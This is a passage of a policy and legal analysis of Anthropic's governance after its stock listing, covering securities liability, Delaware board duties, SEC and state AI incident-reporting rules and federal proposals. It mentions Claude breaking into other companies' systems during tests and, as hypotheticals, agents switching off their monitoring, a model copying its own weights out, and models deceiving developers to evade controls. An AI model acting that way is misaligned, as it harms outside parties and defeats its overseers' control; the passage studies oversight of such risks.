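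Google, Broadcom and AMD supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and they also bought nonvoting stock when it went public. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used its contract rights to influence the company, but a supplier could make a long slowdown expensive even without a vote.

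The founders also have a lot of money at stake. At the offer price, each one's shares were worth about $20 billion, so even after giving away 80%, a founder would keep about $4 billion in stock. The trustees have no such stake, which is the best argument for letting them choose most of the board.

According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), Anthropic admits in the S-1 that human oversight can fail under pressure to raise productivity. The company also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Publishing any incident could therefore lead to legal costs, and a director who considers only those costs will prefer to publish less.

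### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement's main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, also criticized Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

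The signers agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings. They are unlikely to agree on what it should do instead, because they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. The S-1 is good evidence for their claim that Anthropic is racing, and Anthropic itself published the change to its policy.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in October, from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin listed nine things that made Anthropic look like a company in a race, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the first two were ordinary business from before his call to pace the frontier. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled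 both the remark and a letter to Congress saying that the summer's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. He defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

His main argument was that Anthropic raises standards by showing that careful development is possible, which he calls a "race to the top", and that this works far better from the frontier. He then listed costs that Anthropic had accepted for safety over the past year:

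- support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular
- strict biological safeguards that also block some legitimate work
- a delay to Mythos
- a dispute with the Department of War
- support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- the transfer of 5% of its stock to the Public Benefit Fund

A company that cared only about profit would not have done all of this. The fund's shares alone were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive, though he thinks outside circumstances forced some of them.

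But most of what Amodei listed does not answer the charge, because the statement was about speed. Refusing Chinese customers and giving away stock cost Anthropic money without slowing its research, and export controls may help it by slowing its Chinese competitors. Only the Mythos delay directly affects how fast Anthropic moves. Since then the company has added the six-week training delay, the pause on general releases and the 14-day wait. Those steps are recent and short, and Anthropic had well over $200 billion in cash when it took them. Its directors have not yet had to choose between a safety measure and falling clearly behind a rival.

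## What duties come with being a listed company?

Since the IPO, Anthropic has been liable to public investors if it misleads them about its safety measures, but securities law does not require it to have any. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also requires the company's directors to balance profit against other interests and oversee its most serious risks. Stockholders can sue over either duty, though such cases are hard to win.

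### Liability for the registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that it needed to include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

Anthropic has few defenses against such a claim. It could show that a buyer already knew the truth, or that something else caused the loss. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sold the shares) can also argue that they investigated carefully and reasonably believed the statement.

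Suppose an investor bought 1,000 shares at the $83 offer price, and each share was worth $60 when the investor sued over a misleading statement. Anthropic would owe up to $23 a share, or $23,000. If the buyers of all 980 million shares had the same claim, the total would be up to about $22.5 billion.

Anthropic probably reduced its legal risk when it added in November that it had already missed one acceleration in its research, because courts judge the text that took effect. In 2021, the federal appeals court for California and other western states allowed a fraud suit, *In re Alphabet*, against Google's parent company for warning investors about security failures in general without mentioning a software flaw it had already found.

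The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that investors suing under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. Tracing is easy for someone who bought directly in the IPO, but becomes hard for later buyers once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares into the same market. Investors must also sue within three years of the offering.

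Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general fraud rule, has no such tracing requirement. It covers misleading statements in any form, including blog posts and essays, if they are connected with buying or selling securities. But investors must prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is not grounds for a private suit under Rule 10b-5. Investors therefore could not sue Anthropic under the rule just for saying nothing about how many of its AI agents it monitors, but they might have a case if it told them that it monitored every agent while knowing that it did not.

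### When a safety promise becomes evidence

A listed company can face a fraud claim over statements it makes outside its stock market filings. The SEC brought such a claim against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, over a security statement on its website. The statement described password rules and limits on access that, the SEC alleged, the company knew it was not following. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed that claim to proceed and dismissed most of the rest of the case. The SEC dropped what remained in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

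Anthropic has published many statements of this kind. Courts usually treat a claim such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone, but a claim to observe a 14-day waiting period is specific. If Anthropic told the public that it observed the wait while its staff were using a new frontier model for capabilities research on day five, it would be making a false statement of fact. An investor's lawyer could compare Amodei's essay with the internal records.

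If Anthropic instead announced that it was ending the wait, its original promise would not become fraudulent, provided it was sincere when made. Securities law therefore discourages Anthropic from breaking its promises secretly but does little to stop it from dropping them openly.

Even a secret breach would have to be material, and a few days of forbidden research might not matter much to investors in a company worth more than $1 trillion. The share price jumped on the day Amodei announced the wait, but that would give a plaintiff only weak evidence of materiality.

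Statements about the level of risk are harder to challenge because they are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker does not believe it or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, if Anthropic had repeated its public August estimate of "less than a factor of 2" to investors without disclosing its private doubts, the estimate could have misled them even if it was accurate.

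The risk of lawsuits also gives Anthropic a reason to promise less. A vague commitment is harder to sue over, but also harder for METR or an employee to check. Anthropic could instead keep its commitments precise and reduce its legal risk by promptly disclosing any breach.

### Forecasts in an IPO

Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts in 1995. It protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast that proves wrong if the company gave meaningful warnings with it, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbor does not cover statements made in connection with an IPO.

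Anthropic's November 10 announcement therefore lacked this protection, even though it depended on the company's expectations for future models. Courts can still consider the warnings that accompany an IPO forecast, and Anthropic did tell investors that it was relying on expectations. It would not be enough for an investor to show that the expected acceleration never came.

The safe harbor can cover forecasts Anthropic makes as a listed company, such as a later estimate of when it will start a training run. It would not cover a statement that the waiting period is in force, because that is a claim about the present. It also does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

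Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reports that in February the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested also shielding companies from some lawsuits over failing to report how highly publicized events affected them. Depending on its wording, this protection might apply if Anthropic failed to explain how another widely reported break-in by Claude affected its business.

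### What the officers and the auditor certify

Listed companies must have disclosure controls, which are procedures for making sure the people who write their SEC reports get the information that belongs in them. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a title insurance company, because its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customer records, but the executives responsible for its public statements had not.

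Anthropic could have the same problem with its monitoring. If a Claude agent copied valuable data out of the company and a researcher dismissed the alert, the lawyers preparing the next SEC report might never hear about it. Disclosure controls should require someone to pass on serious alerts, but they don't help if nobody notices the incident.

For every annual and quarterly report, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and the financial statements are fair. They also take responsibility for the disclosure controls and confirm that they have evaluated them. An officer who willfully signs a false certificate can face up to 20 years in prison.

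The SEC gives newly listed companies until their second annual report to assess their internal control over financial reporting. The dates below assume that Anthropic's financial year ends on December 31 and that the stock held by outside investors is worth at least $700 million in mid-2027.

| Report | Due | Officers' certificates | Management's assessment of financial controls | Auditor's opinion on financial controls |
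|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report for 2026 | March 31, 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Quarterly reports for 2027 | From May 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Annual report for 2027 | February 29, 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes, under current rules |

The auditor will still audit Anthropic's accounts before 2028 to check whether the numbers are right. The later opinion will address whether the company's procedures can be relied on to keep them right.

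A company that finds a serious flaw in those procedures before its IPO usually discloses it in the prospectus as a "material weakness", a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a large accounting error would go uncaught. It is unclear whether Anthropic disclosed one. Coverage of its S-1 does not appear to mention one, but most of it was about growth, ownership and AI.

None of these certificates or opinions covers the safety controls on Anthropic's models. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC argued that the legal requirement for internal accounting controls extended to cybersecurity, but the judge rejected this. Model safety controls such as sandboxes and jailbreak classifiers are even further from accounting than cybersecurity is.

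### The SEC's plans to relax reporting

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed changes that could delay or remove some of these checks. One of the changes is what Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026) calls a "Five-Year IPO On-Ramp". Even very large newly listed companies could avoid the fullest disclosure rules for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026). The proposals were still pending at the end of October.

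If the SEC adopts its proposed rules and applies them to companies that have already listed, Anthropic might not need its auditor's opinion on financial controls until the early 2030s. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, notes that management would still have to assess the controls every year. A separate SEC proposal would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter (WilmerHale, 2026).

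Another change, which matters more for the safety measures, could let companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that about 81% of the domestic companies the agency had analyzed could do so. Anthropic used a risk factor to announce that it had met its AI research threshold. If it had this option, it could leave similar news out of its regular reports unless another rule required disclosure.

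Anthropic would still have reasons to publish risk factors, because the safe harbor for forecasts partly depends on meaningful warnings. Georgiev supports simpler categories of company but opposes the proposal in its current form. One objection is that Congress meant lighter reporting to be temporary for new companies, whereas the SEC would make it permanent for most.

Stockholders may also lose a way to raise safety questions. In September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule that lets them put proposals on a company's ballot. At Anthropic the founders could defeat any such proposal, but the vote would still show how many other stockholders supported it.

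### When a model breaks into another company

Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents publicly on Form 8-K. They have four business days after deciding that an incident is material, and they cannot unreasonably delay that decision. The attorney general can postpone publication for national security or public safety reasons. Companies must also describe in each annual report how they manage cybersecurity and how the board oversees that work.

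The rule would probably not cover a repeat of last summer's break-ins during testing. Under the SEC's definition, an incident must happen on or through systems the company owns or uses, and it must endanger those systems or the information on them. The test environments meet the first condition because Anthropic was using them. But the second condition is not met, because Claude endangered other companies' systems and data. A company that Claude attacked might have to report the incident if it was listed and the damage was material to it.

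| Event | Would Anthropic have to file within four business days? |
|---|---|
| Claude breaks into another company during a test | Probably not, because Anthropic's own systems and data are not in danger |
| A hacker steals Claude's weights | Yes, if the theft is material |
| Claude copies its own weights to an outside server | Yes, if material, because the SEC's definition can cover accidents and does not require a human attacker |
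| Claude deletes computing jobs on Anthropic's cluster by mistake | Probably not, because the loss is unlikely to be material |

This is a considerable gap, because an AI developer's most alarming failure may not involve a breach of its own computers. Other rules might still require Anthropic to tell investors about a break-in. For example, it would have to report a material lawsuit over the incident, and its next annual report could not describe such break-ins as only a possibility.

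The incident could also be material even if its direct cost to Anthropic were small. If Claude entered a hospital's network and altered patient records, repairs might cost $5 million, a trivial sum for Anthropic. But investors would want to know if large customers were canceling contracts or the government was considering restrictions on the model. Anthropic's lawyers would have to judge these effects before knowing how serious they would become.

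The SEC could also rescind the four-day requirement. Its *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* contains public responses to a petition asking it to do so. Anthropic could close the gap for its own incidents by promising to report any unauthorized entry into outside systems within a fixed time, whether or not it was material to investors.

### The duty to balance

Delaware law does not rank the interests that a public benefit corporation's directors must balance, or specify how much profit they should give up for the public or for the company's stated purpose.

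Courts give directors wide freedom to strike the balance. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict, unless it was so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict for this purpose unless it would create one at an ordinary corporation.

If the board ended the waiting period after reading a careful analysis of the risks and of rivals' progress, a stockholder who thought this reckless and sued would probably lose. But the same rule would protect directors who extended the wait to 90 days and lost billions in revenue, provided they too had considered the question properly. The duty therefore allows Anthropic's directors to put safety ahead of profit more than it requires them to.

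People whom Anthropic harms cannot sue under this duty unless they own enough stock. To sue a listed company's directors, stockholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which many investment funds could hold. Even if the stockholders won, directors would usually not have to pay damages for failing to balance competing interests, unless the charter provided otherwise.

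It is much harder for an outside stockholder to enforce the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a full year before suing and throughout the case. Based on pre-IPO share counts, that would take about 1.2 billion shares, worth roughly $100 billion at the offer price. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

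Someone who bought shares in the IPO could not meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. A high threshold is reasonable because, without one, investors who disliked the trustees' decisions could sue them constantly. But it also protects the trustees from an investor with a sound complaint that they were neglecting their job.

Public benefit corporations must also report to their stockholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's goals for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and its assessment of how well the company has met the goals. Anthropic exceeds the legal minimum by releasing its report to the public every year. But the directors set the standards, and the law does not require an outside audit, though a company's charter or bylaws can.

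### Directors' duty to oversee critical risks

Delaware directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee the company. This duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), and courts now recognize two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any system for learning about serious problems, or they can have one and consciously ignore its warnings. A stockholder who sues must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

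The most relevant application is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died in 2015 after eating its products, which were contaminated with listeria. Managers had received warnings about conditions in the plants, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. It held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors needed their own way to monitor it.

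By the same reasoning, AI safety is mission critical for Anthropic. But a suit alleging that its board had no oversight system would almost certainly fail, because the board has a safety and risk committee and receives the company's risk reports. Sharma adds that, according to the S-1, a red team examines how each model could help cyberattackers before the model is released, and that the findings can lead Anthropic to delay or restrict it.

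A suit over ignored warnings is more plausible. Suppose METR told the committee in March that agents could easily switch off their monitoring, the directors never discussed it again, and an unmonitored agent caused a disaster in September. The minutes would be important evidence. If they instead showed that the directors had ordered repairs and asked for updates, the suit would probably fail even if the repairs had not worked.

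Another obstacle is that successful claims of this kind usually involve a violation of the law, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. They dismissed a similar suit against SolarWinds' directors over the company's security breach, partly because the stockholders had not shown that the company broke any law. Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary, so ignoring it would be weaker grounds for a suit than violating a safety law that applies to it as an AI developer.

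In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers also have a duty of oversight. Executives who see a serious warning in their area must act on it or report it upward. At Anthropic, this would apply to Amodei and probably to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Stockholders usually bring these suits on the company's behalf, so it receives any damages. They often begin by asking to inspect the company's records, a right that Delaware narrowed in March 2025. Companies now usually have to provide only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, and not internal messages. A stockholder might therefore never learn of a warning that reached a director only through Slack.

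Sharma proposes that boards specify who can pause a release, what evidence triggers a pause and who can override one, with the reasons recorded beforehand. Sharma also proposes that the chief financial officer calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. These steps would help Anthropic's directors decide better under pressure and leave a record that they had taken the risk seriously.

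### Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies

Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors who are not executives and have no other close ties to management. Independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose or recommend candidates for the board. A "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors, is exempt from all three requirements.

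Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that it is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. It is an unusual one because the founders control the vote for only three of the seven directors.

Anthropic may not be using every exemption available to a controlled company. In October most of its directors were neither executives nor founders, so it may already have had an independent majority. Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee suggests that Anthropic uses the exemption for nominations, though it may instead be relying on the extra year Nasdaq gives newly listed companies to comply. Controlled companies must disclose any exemption they rely on, so Anthropic's first annual report or the proxy statement for its first annual meeting should show which ones it uses.

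Anthropic must have an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts and its auditor. Nasdaq does not require a safety committee, so the board could abolish its safety and risk committee without breaking the exchange's rules. Doing so would, however, make it easier to bring a suit like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

### Risks to investors and risks to the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic's S-1 describes catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to the company. If a flawed model harmed a million people who could not sue, for example, the harm would matter in a prospectus mainly for its effect on sales.

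The length of the warnings does not answer this objection. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors make up nearly a third of the filing and include extraordinary dangers from Anthropic's models. But Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger considerably.

Chakravorti is right about the prospectus, but the law is the main cause. The SEC requires companies to explain the risks to their investors, but not the risks they pose to everyone else. Its leaders want to narrow disclosure further. According to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026), Atkins argued in February that the rules should be the "minimum effective dose" and grounded in financial materiality. Anthropic also describes catastrophic risks to the public in its risk reports, so readers can find some of this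 information outside the prospectus.

Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" as a remedy. It would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with Oxfam. Its examples include people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on AI. These examples are evidence about AI in general, not Claude, and Anthropic could reasonably decline to answer for other companies' products.

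The register is more useful for finding what Anthropic has overlooked. Chakravorti counts one mention of overreliance on AI in the prospectus and none of the loss of human skills. Both could plausibly result from ordinary use of Claude, and a report about catastrophic risk would probably not cover either. Chakravorti wants companies to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

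Anthropic's public benefit report is already supposed to cover the people the company affects, so Anthropic does not need a new kind of document to report harm to them. Chakravorti complains that its disclosures there describe effort rather than results. Anthropic could respond in the next report with figures for each serious incident, such as how many people outside the company it harmed, how long Anthropic took to tell them and what it paid in compensation.

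## Which AI laws apply to the measures?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the most powerful AI models, and all three apply to Anthropic whether or not its shares are listed. Under these laws, Anthropic must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. None of the three requires the 14-day waiting period, the training delay or METR's access.

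### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws share much of their wording, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from the other two.

All three laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was many times that.

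The table is based on the texts of the laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Since 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
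| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
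| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |

Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. They are tiny for Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A violation could cost the company more by strengthening a stockholder suit against its directors for poor oversight.

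New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. The IPO therefore reduced what Anthropic must tell these two states about its owners, although its securities filings identify large holders of its voting stock.

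### The Frontier Compliance Framework

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from internal use. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

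Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for this purpose instead of using its existing safety policy. It explains on its Transparency Hub that the framework is for meeting legal requirements, while the safety policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be.

The two documents cover different risks. According to the hub, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The thresholds in the voluntary safety policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, so the AI research threshold that Anthropic met in November comes from that policy. California could fine Anthropic for missing its "eyes on everything" goal only if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

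They also differ in how Anthropic can change them. Anthropic must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change to the compliance framework. When it released the framework, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is true of the compliance framework, but Anthropic can still weaken it openly because no regulator has to approve the change.

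In an October criticism of Anthropic that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework is weaker than the safety policy and has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He has a point, because fines, like lawsuits, discourage ambitious promises. But as a result, Anthropic has put its most relevant promises where the states cannot enforce them.

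SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a developer could describe a staff review of new internal models without naming any result that would stop it from using a model. New York's law requires more detail, and the state office that administers it can consider adding reporting requirements.

All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, including statements outside the framework. A state could therefore sue if Anthropic falsely claimed to be observing the waiting period, without showing that any investor lost money. Anthropic could still end the waiting period openly, as it could under securities law.

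The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption would probably cover the February risk rating that Anthropic later raised because of the missing biological weapons filters, if the people responsible did not know the filters were missing and had no good reason to suspect it.

### Models that only Anthropic uses

A company can use a model for research long before releasing it, so rules that apply only at release would miss much of the risk from automated research. Under the state laws, the developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

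Officials could learn from these summaries about a model that Anthropic has not announced, such as the one it kept from full internal use in November. The public will not see the summaries, because all three states exempt them from public records requests. If a summary showed that agents could easily switch off their monitoring, none of these laws would require Anthropic to fix the problem before continuing to use the agents.

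### Which incidents Anthropic must report

The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
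- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Last summer's break-ins would probably not qualify. Nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Even the theft of Claude's weights would not qualify if nobody was injured and no larger harm followed, though Anthropic might have to tell investors.

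The deadlines also start differently. Suppose Anthropic's staff find strong evidence on the morning of Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model has deceived them in this way. A report would be due in New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, because their 72 hours start once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. California would allow until March 16.

### The Illinois audit

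The Illinois audit is the main new check on Anthropic. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Anthropic may pay its auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

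The auditor must report whether Anthropic substantially complied with the law's main requirements, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Internal controls here are the people and procedures that make the company follow its framework, not its accounting controls. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also gets a redacted copy.

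If Anthropic committed in its framework to reviewing its safety tests before using each new model widely, for example, an auditor could check whether it did so. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests were good. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to that kind of judgment, so an audit would not replace it. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than the Illinois law by having licensed outside organizations assess whether a developer's framework is adequate.

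### Staff who report problems

California's whistleblower protections matter most for Anthropic because the company is based there. They apply to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Anthropic may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

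If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, Anthropic must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, give those who do monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

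A covered employee who saw Anthropic violate the waiting period could not report that alone as a violation of SB 53. If the company had publicly claimed to be observing the waiting period, the employee could report a false statement. An engineer outside the safety teams might not count as a covered employee, but California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations. METR's evaluators probably have no protection under these provisions because they are not Anthropic's employees.

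Illinois has similar rules for covered employees and amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith reports a violation of SB 315.

### The EU's additional duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The code adds a duty to give regulators a detailed safety report on each model it covers. It also gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. A repeat of the summer's break-ins would therefore be more likely to be reportable under the code than under the state laws.

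Anthropic did not mention harmful manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but had listed it on the hub by July. The EU code requires developers to assess this risk and SB 53 does not, so Anthropic probably added it because of the EU code.

The EU can also impose much larger fines, of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. The maximum would be about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

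### Amodei's proposals for federal law

Amodei presented his five principles in November as an early outline, not a finished bill. The table matches each principle with the closest measure Anthropic takes now.

| Principle | Anthropic's current measure | What a federal law could change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Risk reports every three to six months | Anthropic could no longer drop the reports by amending its policy |
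| Testing and auditing | Its own tests, with some outside testing | A poor result could stop a release even if Anthropic disagreed |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for METR and others | Anthropic could not simply end the arrangement, and rivals would need evaluators too |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | 14-day waiting period | All leading US developers would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days |
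| Pacing the frontier of AI | Six-week delay to pretraining | The government would have a say in timing that Anthropic now decides alone |

Testing and auditing could change Anthropic's position the most, depending on who makes the final decision. Anthropic now decides for itself whether a model's risks are serious enough to block it. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government would then be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

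The speed limit would probably need embedded evaluators to enforce it, and the White House accord's call for outside evaluation is only voluntary.

### The risk of losing the state laws

A federal law could also remove protections that already exist. An Anthropic draft bill leaked before the five principles came out. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous AI systems. He also said it would make it very hard for the federal government to block those systems. Mowshowitz thought the draft had some good provisions but was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

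This is a serious objection because the state laws have already been enacted and a federal replacement might be weaker. For example, Congress could require risk reports but override the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The objection is to the leaked draft, but a bill based on the five principles would not have to repeat the problem. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its own proposal, said any override of state law should be "surgical". Congress could avoid most of the danger by setting a national minimum and letting states require more. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but the three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them should not be a great burden for Anthropic.

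Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that they may face resistance from the White House. If President Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.
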